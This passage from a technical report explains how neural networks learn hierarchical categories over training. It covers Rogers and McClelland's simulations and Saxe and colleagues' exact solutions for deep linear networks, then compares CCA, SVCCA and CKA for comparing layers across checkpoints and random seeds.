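The trajectory plot is also coarser in time than it looks. Its ten equally spaced points span 1,500 epochs, so they are at least 150 epochs apart, whereas all three cluster trees come from the first 150 epochs. The plot and the trees therefore describe mostly different periods. A tree groups the items correctly as soon as the differences between them become systematic, even if those differences are small, and the plot shows the differences growing.

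### Why the broad groups separate first

Rogers and McClelland explain the order by following the weight changes. The network learns by gradient descent, using back-propagation to calculate how each weight should change. Back-propagation compares the outputs with the correct answers and passes the errors back through the weights, layer by layer. Each item's input unit has its own weights to the representation units, and these change only when that item is the input. Oak and pine share most of their properties, so they produce similar errors and their weights move in similar directions. Salmon shares few properties with them, so its weights move in a different direction.

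This explains why similar items stay together, but not why the birds and the fish take so long to separate, which is partly due to the weights that lead from the representation units towards the outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network already separates plants from animals but gives all four animals the same representation, and that its output for any animal is 0.5 for both "has skin" and "can fly". All four animals have skin, so each produces an error of +0.5. These errors add up to +2.0, and the weights move steadily in one direction. For "can fly", the canary and the robin each produce +0.5 and the salmon and the sunfish each produce −0.5. These errors add up to zero, so the weight changes from the birds and the fish cancel.

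The other part of the explanation is that an error passes back strongly only through weights that are already useful. If we ignore the intermediate layer, the signal reaching a representation unit is roughly the output error multiplied by the weight between them. An error of 0.5 gives a signal of 1.0 through a weight of 2, but only 0.01 through a weight of 0.02. While the weights to "can fly" remain disorganised, they pass back almost nothing that could push the birds and the fish apart, but they can't become organised until the birds and the fish differ a little. Weak signals accumulate slowly until the two groups begin to separate. The changes in the weights and the representations then strengthen each other, and the split speeds up. The same thing then happens within each pair. Later theorists worked out the exact mathematics of such stages for simpler networks.

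Rogers and McClelland also found this order in the training data. They measured how strongly each pair of properties occurs together across the eight items, then broke the result down into its main patterns, ranked by how much of it each accounted for. The first pattern separated plants from animals, the second birds from fish, and the third trees from flowers. Patterns that distinguish individual items came later. The snapshots showed that gradient descent learns the patterns in roughly this order, which suggests that a researcher could have forecast much of the trajectory from the list of facts without training the network.

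### Error signals and the canary

In a second, more unusual use of training-time data, Rogers and McClelland gave the network the canary as input and calculated the average size of the error signal that reached the representation units from three sets of outputs. The first set distinguishes plants from animals and includes "can move" and "has roots". The second distinguishes birds from fish, with outputs such as "can fly" and "has gills". The third distinguishes the canary from the robin, with outputs such as "is red" and "can sing". They plotted these signals over training, along with the network's answers about the canary and the distances between the corresponding groups.

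As the plants and animals begin to separate, the error signal from properties like "can move" is much stronger than the signal from "can fly" or "can sing", so it does more to shape the canary's representation. The signal from "can move" dies out once the network gives the right answer, because no error is left to send back.

This is stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing, because gradient descent calculates the changes to the canary's weights from these signals. However, the average size of the signals leaves out their direction, so it can be large even when strong signals push a unit in opposite directions and cancel out. The signals also have to be measured during training, because by epoch 3,500 all the outputs are nearly correct and all the error signals are close to zero.

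In the plots, the network learns that the canary has wings well before it learns that the canary is yellow. Yet each epoch gives it more practice with yellow, because "is yellow" is true of three items in this set of facts and "has wings" of only two. This result counts against the simpler of two explanations of why a network learns some properties sooner than others, which is that it learns the most frequent ones first.

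| Property | True of | When the network learns it for the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Can grow | All eight items | First, before the items separate |
| Can move | The four animals | As animals separate from plants |
| Has wings | Canary, robin | As birds separate from fish |
| Is yellow | Canary, daisy, sunfish | As the canary separates from the robin |
| Can sing | Canary | As the canary separates from the robin |

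Wings go together with feathers, flying and being a bird, and all of these properties help to separate the two birds from the two fish. Once the birds have similar representations, training on the robin also improves the network's answers about the canary. Yellow is found among birds, fish and flowers and does not go together with any other property, so the network has to distinguish the canary from the robin before it can get the canary's colour right. Rogers and McClelland call the decisive factor coherent covariation, the tendency of a set of properties to occur together. Frequency had only a slight effect, which was on how strongly the network activated properties learned at the same level.

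"Can grow" doesn't help to decide between the explanations, since it is both the most frequent kind of property and the easiest to generalise. The evidence against the frequency explanation therefore comes mainly from wings and yellow, but wings is also an answer to "has" while yellow is an answer to "is".

A later simulation in the book controls for both differences. Rogers and McClelland used a larger set of items and added four properties, "bright", "dull", "large" and "small", each an answer to "is" and true of eight items. Size was correlated with other properties among the plants, where all the trees were large and all the flowers small, and brightness was correlated with other properties among the animals. After 3,000 epochs they worked out how the network would represent new items. It grouped new items with roots by size and new items with skin by brightness. Frequency can't explain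 that difference, but they tested the network at only one point in training, so the result doesn't show the order of learning.

### Visible only during training

A cluster tree of the trained network's representation units shows the hierarchy, with the two birds together, the animals together and the plants apart from them. An analyst with only that tree could fairly conclude that the network had organised its items by kind, but could not tell that the broadest division came first, that the divisions came in fairly distinct stages, or that different properties shaped the canary's representation at different times.

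Damaging the trained network could suggest the order in which items separated during training, but couldn't establish it. Rogers and McClelland added random noise to the weights between the item units and the representation units to imitate semantic dementia, a disease in which patients lose knowledge of concepts. Patients tend to lose specific knowledge before general knowledge, and the damaged network did the same, reversing the order of its development. However, the effect of this damage depends on the final distances between the items' representations. Items that are close together are easy to confuse, whatever the order in which they separated.

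Temporary errors leave even less trace in the trained network. In a larger version of the simulation, with 21 items, the pine is the only plant without leaves. The network receives the correct answer about the pine throughout training, but at epoch 1,500 it still strongly activates "has leaves" for it. It also fails to activate "can sing" for the canary, although its outputs are correct that the canary can fly and that the pine has no legs. The pine's representation is still so close to those of the other plants that what the network learns from them overwhelms the correction. Both errors fade once the representations of the two items move away from their neighbours. Rogers and McClelland compare these errors with children's mistakes, such as insisting that an echidna in a picture has feet when none are visible.

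Whole groupings can also disappear during training. In another simulation, Rogers and McClelland required the network to give an item's "is" properties, which mainly describe its appearance, whatever question it was asked. After 500 epochs the items formed small clusters based largely on colour, but by epoch 2,500 they had regrouped by kind. The training examples stayed the same throughout, so the regrouping came from learning. In two other versions, appearance dominated only at the beginning of training, and the items reorganised in much the same way.

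The colour clusters also show that progressive differentiation doesn't always hold. The network in that simulation replaced one arrangement with another, rather than simply dividing broad categories into finer ones. Rogers and McClelland deny that their network has any built-in preference for general categories. It first separates the groups defined by the strongest pattern of shared properties, so a broad category whose members have little in common, such as toys, may not emerge early.

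### A small world made by hand

The original set of facts has eight items and 36 possible answers, all derived from a diagram that was already a hierarchy, so it is unsurprising that the final representations form one. The informative result is the order in which the hierarchy appeared, though that also followed from how the facts overlap. The larger set has 21 items but is just as artificial. Rogers and McClelland concede that these simulations don't capture the full richness of human concepts, and they conjecture that this is mainly due to the sparse training material, not the learning mechanism. They had no realistic body of text or images to test this on.

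Most of Rogers and McClelland's conclusions concern children. For example, very young infants seem to know that unsupported objects fall and that objects don't vanish, and some psychologists take this as a sign of innate knowledge. Rogers and McClelland reply that a learner who starts with nearly identical representations of everything would learn such universal facts very quickly, as their network does with "can grow". The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but confirming it would require evidence from infants.

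They asked fewer questions about the network itself. The book plots only one set of paths, so it doesn't show how much the paths vary between runs that differ only in their seeds. They also argue that each wave of differentiation prepares the way for the next, so that birds and fish can't separate properly until animals have separated from plants. The error signals and the timing support this, but the book doesn't test it by preventing the first split and checking whether the second still occurs.

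## Theory of networks whose whole training path can be calculated

Rogers and McClelland followed error signals through a simulated network to explain why broad categories separate first. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli then found a simpler kind of network in which a formula gives the weights at every moment of training, which let them prove the order of learning. They published the formula in two 2013 papers, *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* and *Learning hierarchical category structure in deep neural networks*. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2019) uses it to account for many findings about how children acquire concepts.

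### A network with the nonlinearity removed

Saxe and colleagues used a deep linear network, in which each unit outputs its weighted sum without applying the fixed function that an ordinary unit would. Their basic version has input units for items, a hidden layer, and an output unit for each property. This report calls it a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights, one leading into the hidden layer and one leading out. The 2013 papers call it a three-layer network because they count the input as a layer.

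A deep linear network can compute only what a network without a hidden layer could. If a weight of 2 leads into a hidden unit and a weight of 3 leads out, the output is six times the input, and a single weight of 6 would do the same. But the two networks learn differently, because the deep one still has the mutual dependence that Rogers and McClelland described, in which each set of weights hardly changes while the other is tiny. Without the nonlinearity, the equations that describe its learning can be solved.

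### Splitting the facts into modes

The worked example in these papers has four items: canary, salmon, oak and rose. The simulations in the 2018 preprint of the 2019 paper use seven properties. One is true of all four items (say, "can grow"), one is true of only the two animals, one is true of only the two plants, and each of the other four is true of a single item, such as "can fly" for the canary. These facts form a table of ones and zeros with seven rows, one per property, and four columns, one per item.

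Singular value decomposition is a standard way to write any such table as a sum of simple patterns, which Saxe and colleagues call modes. Each mode pairs a grouping of the items with a grouping of the properties and has a strength, s, called its singular value.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | + | + | + | + | 2.65 |
| Animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1.73 |
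| Canary against salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 |

Counting shared properties gives the strength of each mode. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For the mode that separates animals from plants, the square of the strength is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, so the strength is about 1.73. For the mode that separates the canary from the salmon, the square is 3 − 2 = 1, so the strength is 1. The broad distinction is stronger because the members of each group share properties that the other group lacks.

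To show that this holds beyond one small table, Saxe and colleagues generated properties from a family tree. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and passes down the branches, with a small chance of changing sign on each. With four items and a 10% chance of change, two items on the same main branch have a similarity of 0.64, and items on different main branches have a similarity of 0.41. The same sum gives a squared strength of 1 + 0.64 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 0.82 for the broad distinction and 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 for the fine ones. They proved that strength falls with each level down in any regular tree of this kind.

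But the rule depends on the data. If the two animals had mostly opposite properties, with a similarity of −0.4, and neither resembled the plants at all, the broad distinction would have a squared strength of 0.6 and the fine one 1.4. In 2019, Saxe and colleagues used structures like this to explain why people in some experiments learn middle-level categories such as "bird" before broader ones.

### The learning curve of one mode

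Let a(t) be the strength with which the network has learned a mode after t passes through the data. It is the product of two numbers, the mode's strength in the weights into the hidden layer and its strength in the weights out of it. If the two are equal, gradient descent changes a at the rate

(2/T) × a × (s − a)

Here T is the time constant, equal to 1 divided by the learning rate. The factor s − a is the error that remains, and the factor a reflects the need for useful weights to carry the error signal. Solving the equation from a starting strength a0 gives

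a(t) = s e^(2st/T) / (e^(2st/T) − 1 + s/a0)

In a one-layer network, which connects inputs directly to outputs, the rate is (s − a)/T, without the factor a. Starting from zero, its curve is

a(t) = s (1 − e^(−t/T))

For example, if two modes have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at a strength of 0.01, the stronger mode initially grows at 2 × 0.01 × 3.99 ≈ 0.08 per unit of T in the two-layer network. This is about fifty times slower than in the one-layer network, where it grows at 4.

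| Time | Two-layer, s = 4 | Two-layer, s = 1 | One-layer, s = 4 | One-layer, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75T | 2.01 | 0.04 | 2.11 | 0.53 |
| 1.5T | 3.99 | 0.17 | 3.11 | 0.78 |
| 2.3T | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.60 | 0.90 |
| 5T | 4.00 | 1.00 | 3.97 | 0.99 |

The two-layer network reaches half of a mode's final strength at (T/2s) × ln(s/a0 − 1), which is about 0.75T for the stronger mode and 2.30T for the weaker one. The one-layer network reaches half strength at 0.69T for both modes. At 1.5T the two-layer network has almost fully learned the stronger mode but only 17% of the weaker one, while the one-layer network has learned 78% of each.

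Learning in the two-layer network looks like a series of jumps, although the weights never change suddenly. Each mode grows by a steady percentage from the start, but the growth is too small to notice until late. A smaller starting strength delays the rise but doesn't slow it. With a0 at 0.0001, the weaker mode reaches half strength at 4.61T instead of 2.30T, but it still takes about 2.2T to climb from 10% to 90%. The time at which a jump appears in checkpoints therefore depends partly on how small the initial weights were.

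The solution also gives the hidden representations. Each item's coordinate along a mode is its position in that mode's grouping, multiplied by the square root of a(t). In the four-item example with a0 = 0.0001, the canary is 0.44 from the salmon and 1.30 from the oak at 3.5T. By the end of training, these distances have grown to 1.41 and 1.65. Saxe and colleagues calculated such coordinates for a hierarchy of eight items and plotted the paths with multidimensional scaling. Their plot closely resembles Rogers and McClelland's, although they calculated it from the equations.

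The starting weights still determine how the whole arrangement is rotated among the hidden units. Two networks that start from different small random weights therefore end up with different activity in individual units but nearly the same similarities between items. Networks that start from large random weights can learn the same outputs but have quite different similarities between items.

### What the solution assumes

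The formula requires gradual learning, with a learning rate well below 1 divided by the largest strength. The two sets of weights must also start with roughly equal strength in each mode, and the modes must start out separate so that they don't compete for the same hidden units. Small random starting weights approximately satisfy these last two conditions. In simulations of ten networks with such weights, the measured curves closely matched the calculated ones.

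The remaining condition is that the inputs are uncorrelated. Giving each item its own input unit, as in Rogers and McClelland's simulations, satisfies it exactly. Pictures and words don't meet this condition, and Saxe and colleagues accept that it is unlikely to hold exactly in any natural domain. In a special case they could solve, correlations between inputs sped up learning when they matched the distinctions that mattered for the task and slowed it down when they didn't.

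Depth also changes the shape of the curve. With three sets of weights instead of two, the rate becomes (3/T) × a^(4/3) × (s − a). At a strength of 0.01, this is about a third of the two-layer rate, so the strength stays small for longer. It then rises more steeply.

### The same outputs from different histories

The one-layer and two-layer networks both end with every mode at its full strength s. They compute the same outputs for every input, so no test of their final behaviour could show that one learned the modes in sequence and the other learned them together. Inspecting the networks would show that one has a hidden layer, but even the weights are not always enough to tell two training histories apart.

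Suppose two copies of the two-layer network have the same hidden layer and the same data, but the weaker mode starts at 0.4 in the first copy and 0.01 in the second. By the formula, the first copy learns half of the weaker mode by 0.20T and half of the stronger one by 0.75T, while the second learns the stronger mode first, as usual. If each mode starts divided equally between the two sets of weights, both copies finish with identical weights.

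### When the network thinks that salmon can fly

Children sometimes hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues show that a two-layer network makes similar errors even when its training data are fixed and error-free. The network's answer about one property of one item is a sum of contributions from all the modes, which the network learns at different times.

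The table gives each mode's full contribution to "can fly" in the four-item example. The mode that distinguishes the oak from the rose contributes nothing.

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Animals against plants | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Canary against salmon | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

After the network learns the mode shared by all items, it gives each of the four items a value of 0.25 for flying, the average over all four. Learning to separate animals from plants then moves the oak towards the correct value of 0, but moves the salmon towards 0.5, the average for animals. Only the mode that distinguishes the canary from the salmon brings the salmon back to 0. Because the modes overlap a little in time, the salmon's value never quite reaches 0.5. With a0 at 0.0001, the salmon's value peaks at about 0.43 near 3.5T,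 when the canary's is 0.53, and falls below 0.01 by 7T.

As the salmon's value for "can fly" goes from 0.25 to 0.5, its squared error rises from 0.06 to 0.25, but the network as a whole improves. Over the same period the canary's squared error falls from 0.56 to 0.25 and the errors on the oak and the rose disappear, so the total for "can fly" drops from 0.75 to 0.50. The false attribution is therefore not visible in the loss curve, and it is not visible in the final outputs either.

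In a one-layer network that starts from zero, the same three contributions to the salmon's answer grow in proportion and always cancel, so the answer stays at zero. Saxe and colleagues prove more generally that each answer in a one-layer network moves steadily from its starting value to the correct one.

How widely the network generalizes a new fact also depends on when it learns the fact. Suppose a researcher pauses training and teaches the network that the canary has a new property, changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property. The network then extends the property to other items according to how similar their hidden representations are to the canary's. In the four-item example, the salmon would get a value of 0.91 for the property if training paused at 3.5T, but only 0.37 at the end of training. Young children also extend new facts more widely than older children do.

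An early error can become permanent if the hidden layer is too small. With fewer hidden units than modes, a linear network learns only the strongest modes, one for each hidden unit. A network with two hidden units would learn the mode for all items and the mode that separates animals from plants, so the salmon's value for flying would stay at 0.5. An analyst who found this error in a trained network couldn't tell from the outputs alone whether the network had too few hidden units or training had stopped early.

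### If the data already give the answer

The theory weakens one argument for saving checkpoints, because anyone with the table of facts can calculate the strengths of the modes, list them in order and work out when each temporary error will appear without training a network. Rogers and McClelland's analysis of their training data had already suggested that this was possible. If the calculation is right, watching the network learn only confirms it.

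For some kinds of data, the calculation also predicts which categories the network will learn at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category hidden in noise, and showed that how well a network can recover it depends on a single number:

coherence = signal × (items in the category × properties in the category) / √(all items × all properties)

The signal compares how often the category's properties occur inside the category and outside it. It equals 1 if they occur 40% of the time inside and 10% of the time outside. With that signal, a category of 40 items and 40 properties among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties has a coherence of 1.26. A category of 30 items and 30 properties has a coherence of 0.71, which is below the threshold of 1, so the network doesn't learn it. This makes Rogers and McClelland's idea of coherent covariation a quantity that researchers can calculate in advance.

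The objection is sound for networks that meet the conditions. But the data determine the order only if all the modes start at similar, small strengths, and a different start can reverse it, as in the example of the two copies. Correlated inputs can also change the order. If the recorded order differs from the calculated one, a researcher learns that some condition fails, which the list of facts couldn't have shown. The calculation can't be done for a language model, because nobody has an equivalent table of modes for what such a model learns.

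### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

In 2013 Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on a network whose hidden units use the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. They gave it 32 separate inputs, each with 1,000 properties generated from a tree, and tracked seven of the modes. The network learned them along curves much like the calculated ones, with some delay. They added that the agreement probably depends on the problem.

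They also explained why the formula should become less accurate as a tanh network's weights grow. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, with an output of 0.0997 for an input of 0.1, so a network with small weights behaves almost linearly. For an input of 2, the output is only 0.96. This argument doesn't cover ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, because they bend exactly at zero however small the weights are.

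In linear networks, the layers grow at approximately the same rate, which keeps the two sets of weights in balance. Basu, Mukherjee and Vasudevan (2019) found in *Layer Dynamics of Linearised Neural Nets* that the ReLU nonlinearity breaks this symmetry. If the layers no longer grow together, a single number per mode isn't enough to describe the network's progress.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) uses the linear solution as a component of a theory of ReLU networks, which it develops by calculating the training of linear modules. This is reasonable because a ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged, so the network is linear for any fixed pattern of active units. But the pattern changes from input to input and during training, which makes the approach difficult.

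*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (2025), a position paper, argues that models without nonlinear units can explain several puzzling behaviours of real networks. One is grokking, in which a network starts to handle new examples correctly long after it has fitted its training data. The paper argues that researchers should check whether the layered structure alone produces a behaviour before attributing it to the data or the nonlinearity. This is a sensible first test, but a linear model that reproduces a behaviour shows only that layers are sufficient to cause it. A nonlinear network may produce the same behaviour for a different reason.

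*Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) finds saddle points, places in the loss where the slope is zero and training can stall, in a model of nonlinear learning that doesn't need several layers. This disagrees with the linear theory, in which a one-layer network has no saddle points and every plateau comes from depth. If the finding holds for larger networks, the plateaus that researchers see between checkpoints may have more than one cause. Researchers can also use the geometry of the loss to divide training into stages.

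According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), many analyses of simplified networks find that training acquires some components of a task before others. This qualitative result has held up better than the exact solution, which the paper notes requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights aligned with the task.

The order in which a network learns modes depends on the training method as well as the data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent on two-layer linear networks with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of a newer method called Muon. Spectral gradient descent rescales each update so that all its modes have the same size. It learns faster but no longer learns the stronger modes first. In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the weights for both modes would grow at the same constant speed. The weaker mode would finish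 first, because its weights need to reach only 1, while the stronger mode's need to reach 2.

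## Measuring how similar layers are at different checkpoints

Saxe and colleagues could calculate how the hidden layer of a linear network changes during training. In larger networks, researchers have to measure the change, usually with a score that runs from 0 for unrelated layers to 1 for equivalent ones. They can use it to compare a layer at two checkpoints of one run or in two different runs.

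### Why units have no fixed counterparts

Comparing two layers unit by unit can be misleading because the order of hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so two runs with different seeds need not arrive at the same order. Within a single run, each unit keeps its position, but the property it responds to can still shift to other units.

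A property may also be spread over many units. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two image networks from different seeds and looked for weighted combinations of units that behaved alike in both. In a layer of 512 units, keeping only the best 25 combinations gave nearly full accuracy. Keeping 100 individual units gave lower accuracy than keeping 20 of these combinations.

Similarity measures compare whole layers. The researcher feeds the same n inputs to both networks and writes each layer's activity as a table with one row per input and one column per unit, then subtracts each column's average from its entries. Let X and Y be the resulting tables for the first and second networks.

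### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) searches for a weighted combination of the units in X and a weighted combination of the units in Y whose values rise and fall together across the inputs as closely as possible. If a and b are the two lists of weights, the best correlation is

ρ₁ = the largest possible value of corr(Xa, Yb)

The method then finds the next best pair, which must be uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has one pair for each unit in the smaller layer. The average of the correlations is the similarity score:

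CCA similarity = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₚ) / p

Reordering, rotating or stretching the units doesn't change the CCA score, because different weights can always compensate. But CCA counts a combination of units that barely varies as much as one that varies a lot. Raghu and colleagues give the example of a 50-dimensional layer and two 200-dimensional layers that contain it. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one and useful information in the other, yet CCA scores both as equally similar to the 50-dimensional layer. Their variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first discards the directions in which a layer's activity hardly varies, then applies CCA to the remaining directions, which account for 99% of the variation.

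Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that any measure unaffected by arbitrary stretching gives the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are inputs, whatever the layer has learned. In the invented example of the sparrow, the trout and the birch, which has three items and two units, the CCA similarity between any two of the three checkpoints is exactly 1, although the arrangements differ.

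### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the relationships between inputs instead of matching units. For each pair of inputs, the researcher multiplies their activation vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The result, called a dot product, is large and positive when the two vectors point the same way. If K holds these products for the first layer and L holds them for the second,

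linear CKA = sum of (K × L) / √(sum of K² × sum of L²)

where each sum covers every cell of the n-by-n table. An equivalent formula uses the units directly, ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

At the end of training, the sparrow is at (1.2, 1.0), the trout at (1.2, −0.8) and the birch at (−1.3, 0.1). Subtracting each unit's average gives (0.83, 0.90), (0.83, −0.90) and (−1.67, 0). The dot product of sparrow and trout is 0.83 × 0.83 − 0.90 × 0.90, or about −0.12. The other cells are computed the same way.

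| Pair | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, sparrow | 0.01 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Trout, trout | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| Birch, birch | 0.01 | 1.78 | 2.78 |
| Sparrow, trout | −0.01 | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Sparrow, birch | 0 | −0.89 | −1.39 |
| Trout, birch | −0.01 | −0.89 | −1.39 |

To compare the middle checkpoint with the end, we multiply the two columns row by row and add the products, counting the last three rows twice because each of those pairs fills two cells of the full table. The total is 11.14. The square roots of the columns' sums of squares are 2.67 and 4.47, so the linear CKA is 11.14 / (2.67 × 4.47), or about 0.93.

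The CKA score of 0.93 is high even though the sparrow and the trout are almost in the same place at the middle checkpoint and 1.80 apart at the end. CKA weights each direction by how much the activity varies along it, so the split between the animals and the tree dominates the result. A researcher who saw only the score could conclude that the layer had nearly finished changing by the middle checkpoint.

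The starting arrangement is random, yet it also scores 0.73 against the final one. Two arrangements of only three items can't differ much, and real measurements that use too few inputs have the same problem.

CKA is unaffected by reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling a representation, but it changes when individual directions are stretched. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith and colleagues consider this the right compromise, because the strongest directions tend to be similar in networks that start from different random weights. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights and checked how often each layer's most similar layer in another copy was the one in the same position. This happened 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, compared with 9.9% or 15.1% with SVCCA and 1.4% or 10.6% with plain CCA, depending on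 how they summarised the correlations. All the measures did reasonably well on transformers, so the large gap may be specific to that kind of image network. The paper does not compare checkpoints, though researchers now often use CKA for that purpose. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024), which follows layers through training, calls linear CKA a leading choice.

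### Which layers settle first

Raghu and colleagues trained two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, and used SVCCA to compare every layer at several points in training with every layer of the finished network. Layers near the input approached their final form earlier than layers further up, except for the very top ones. The researchers reported the same tendency in a recurrent network.

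They then tried to use the order in a method they called freeze training, which stops updating the lower layers partway through. In a ten-layer network, for example, layer 3 would stop changing after 30% of training. This saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images, averaged over ten runs. The experiment supports the idea that lower layers need less training, but it doesn't test the measured order very closely, because the researchers fixed an evenly spaced schedule in advance instead of freezing each layer when its curve levelled off.

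A curve that compares a layer at each checkpoint with its state at the end of training always ends at 1, and its early height depends partly on how much the layer changes during training. A layer that barely changes from its random starting state would seem to converge almost immediately. Raghu and colleagues say only that layers broadly converge "bottom up", and researchers soon found a counterexample in a language model.

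### A language model compared with taggers

In *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, Saphra and Lopez (2018) trained a recurrent language model with two hidden layers on 227 million words and symbols of English Wikipedia and recorded its activity after each of 50 epochs. The second hidden layer settled slightly before the first, the reverse of the pattern in image networks. Saphra and Lopez suggested that their much larger training set explained the difference.

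A comparison with the final model shows when a layer changes but not what it has learned, so they also trained separate networks, called taggers, to predict a label for the next word instead of the word itself. The labels were parts of speech (such as noun or verb), categories of meaning, or the Wikipedia article the text came from, which served as its topic. They then used SVCCA to measure how closely each layer of the language model, at each epoch, resembled the matching layer of the finished tagger. A layer that came to resemble the part-of-speech tagger presumably held similar information.

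Saphra and Lopez trained a second copy of the language model from different starting weights to see how high the similarity scores could be expected to go. Its similarity to the first copy was only about 0.64, so they didn't expect any tagger to score higher. For a low reference point, they trained taggers on randomly shuffled labels. Those taggers still scored above zero because their representations had to encode the same text.

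The hidden layers were most similar to the tagger for broad parts of speech and least similar to the topic tagger. Similarity to the topic tagger also took longest to stabilise. For a time it was lower than similarity to the tagger trained on shuffled topics, but it rose later. Saphra and Lopez concluded that the model learned parts of speech early and continued to learn about topic. They thought the model might first discard the long-range context that identifies a topic, then recover it as it learned to retain content words for longer.

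The layer that turns each word into a vector changed differently. It resembled all the taggers at first and became less like them as training went on, a decline that measuring only the finished layer would have missed. The decline apparently happened because the model first learned simple properties of words, which help with any language task, and later replaced them with more specialised ones.

The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues cites this study as showing that syntax emerges before semantics. That is a reasonable reading of the main experiment, but the evidence is too narrow to establish a general law. The clearest contrast is between parts of speech and topic, and a topic is a property of a whole article, not the meaning of a word. The taggers for meaning scored below the broad part-of-speech tagger, but they were trained on a different collection of texts, whereas the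 part-of-speech and topic taggers were trained on Wikipedia, like the language model. When Saphra and Lopez switched to labels for the current word instead of the next one, the broad part-of-speech tagger lost its consistent lead.

At each epoch, they also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a label directly from a layer. The probes' results hardly changed during training, even though the model was improving. The probing experiments also took days, compared with hours for SVCCA, because each checkpoint needs its own probe, whereas SVCCA needs only one tagger for all the checkpoints.

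### Agreement between seeds

Saphra and Lopez had one other run with which to compare their model. The PolyPythias checkpoints let Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compare five runs at each of the suite's five sizes, the smallest with 14 million weights. They didn't compare hidden layers. They compared the probabilities that the models gave to possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

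KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that two models give to the same token. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the other gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. It would be 0 if the models agreed exactly. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of text and found four phases.

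| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | The models' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost unchanged | Nearly equal probability for every token |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Approach overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly | In-context learning improves |

The loss fell throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 the seeds all got better at predicting text while becoming less like one another, presumably because they began to use context in different ways. Researchers with only the finished models could measure how much the seeds differed, but could not tell that they had been more alike at step 256.

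Model size mattered mainly in the last phase. Larger models converged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they began. Representations from different seeds became more similar for frequent words and for function words such as "the", but for rare tokens they were less similar at the end of training than at the start. MultiBERTs showed the same fall and slow rise in similarity, though its checkpoints begin too late to cover the first two phases.

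Trott found a similar pattern in a more specific behaviour, the choice between "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". At first the seeds' preferences were uncorrelated. The correlation rose sharply between about 0.5 and 1 billion tokens, dipped, and then rose again in the larger models. The initial lack of correlation is partly a result of the measure. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models have a low KL divergence when both give every token nearly equal probability, but their small random deviations don't correlate.

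Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the formation of induction heads may stabilise training, because the last phase begins as in-context learning improves. This inference rests only on timing, and van der Wal and colleagues warn that changes early in training may happen so consistently across seeds that their timing is weak evidence of which changes depend on which.

Two networks can produce the same outputs even when their hidden layers have a low linear CKA. Suppose both compute their answer from the same two properties, which are equally variable and uncorrelated. One network has ten identical units for the first property and one for the second, and the other has the reverse. The next layer can use smaller weights for the duplicated units, so the outputs are identical, but the linear CKA is 2 × 10 / (10² + 1), or about 0.20. With 100 duplicates it would be 0.02. *Contravariance Theory*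 (2026) proves more generally that networks with the same function can have a linear CKA that tends to zero. Two networks can also have identical hidden layers and give opposite answers if their final weights differ. Fehlauer and colleagues' phases therefore describe the models' predictions, and the hidden layers may change at different times.

### OLMo checkpoints against the untrained model

In *Semantic Alignment of AI Models*, Ashoff and Rodu (2026) examined internal activity in OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They took short example sentences from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and recorded the model's vector for one word in each, such as "break" in "he finally got his big break". They did this at 15 checkpoints from the main stage of pretraining and compared each checkpoint with the untrained model.

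Their topological measure tracks how points join into groups as the distance allowed between neighbours grows, much like the join heights in a cluster tree. They repeated the calculation on random subsets of the words and tested whether the results from two checkpoints differed by more than chance would explain. The method works for layers of any width and is unaffected by overall scale.

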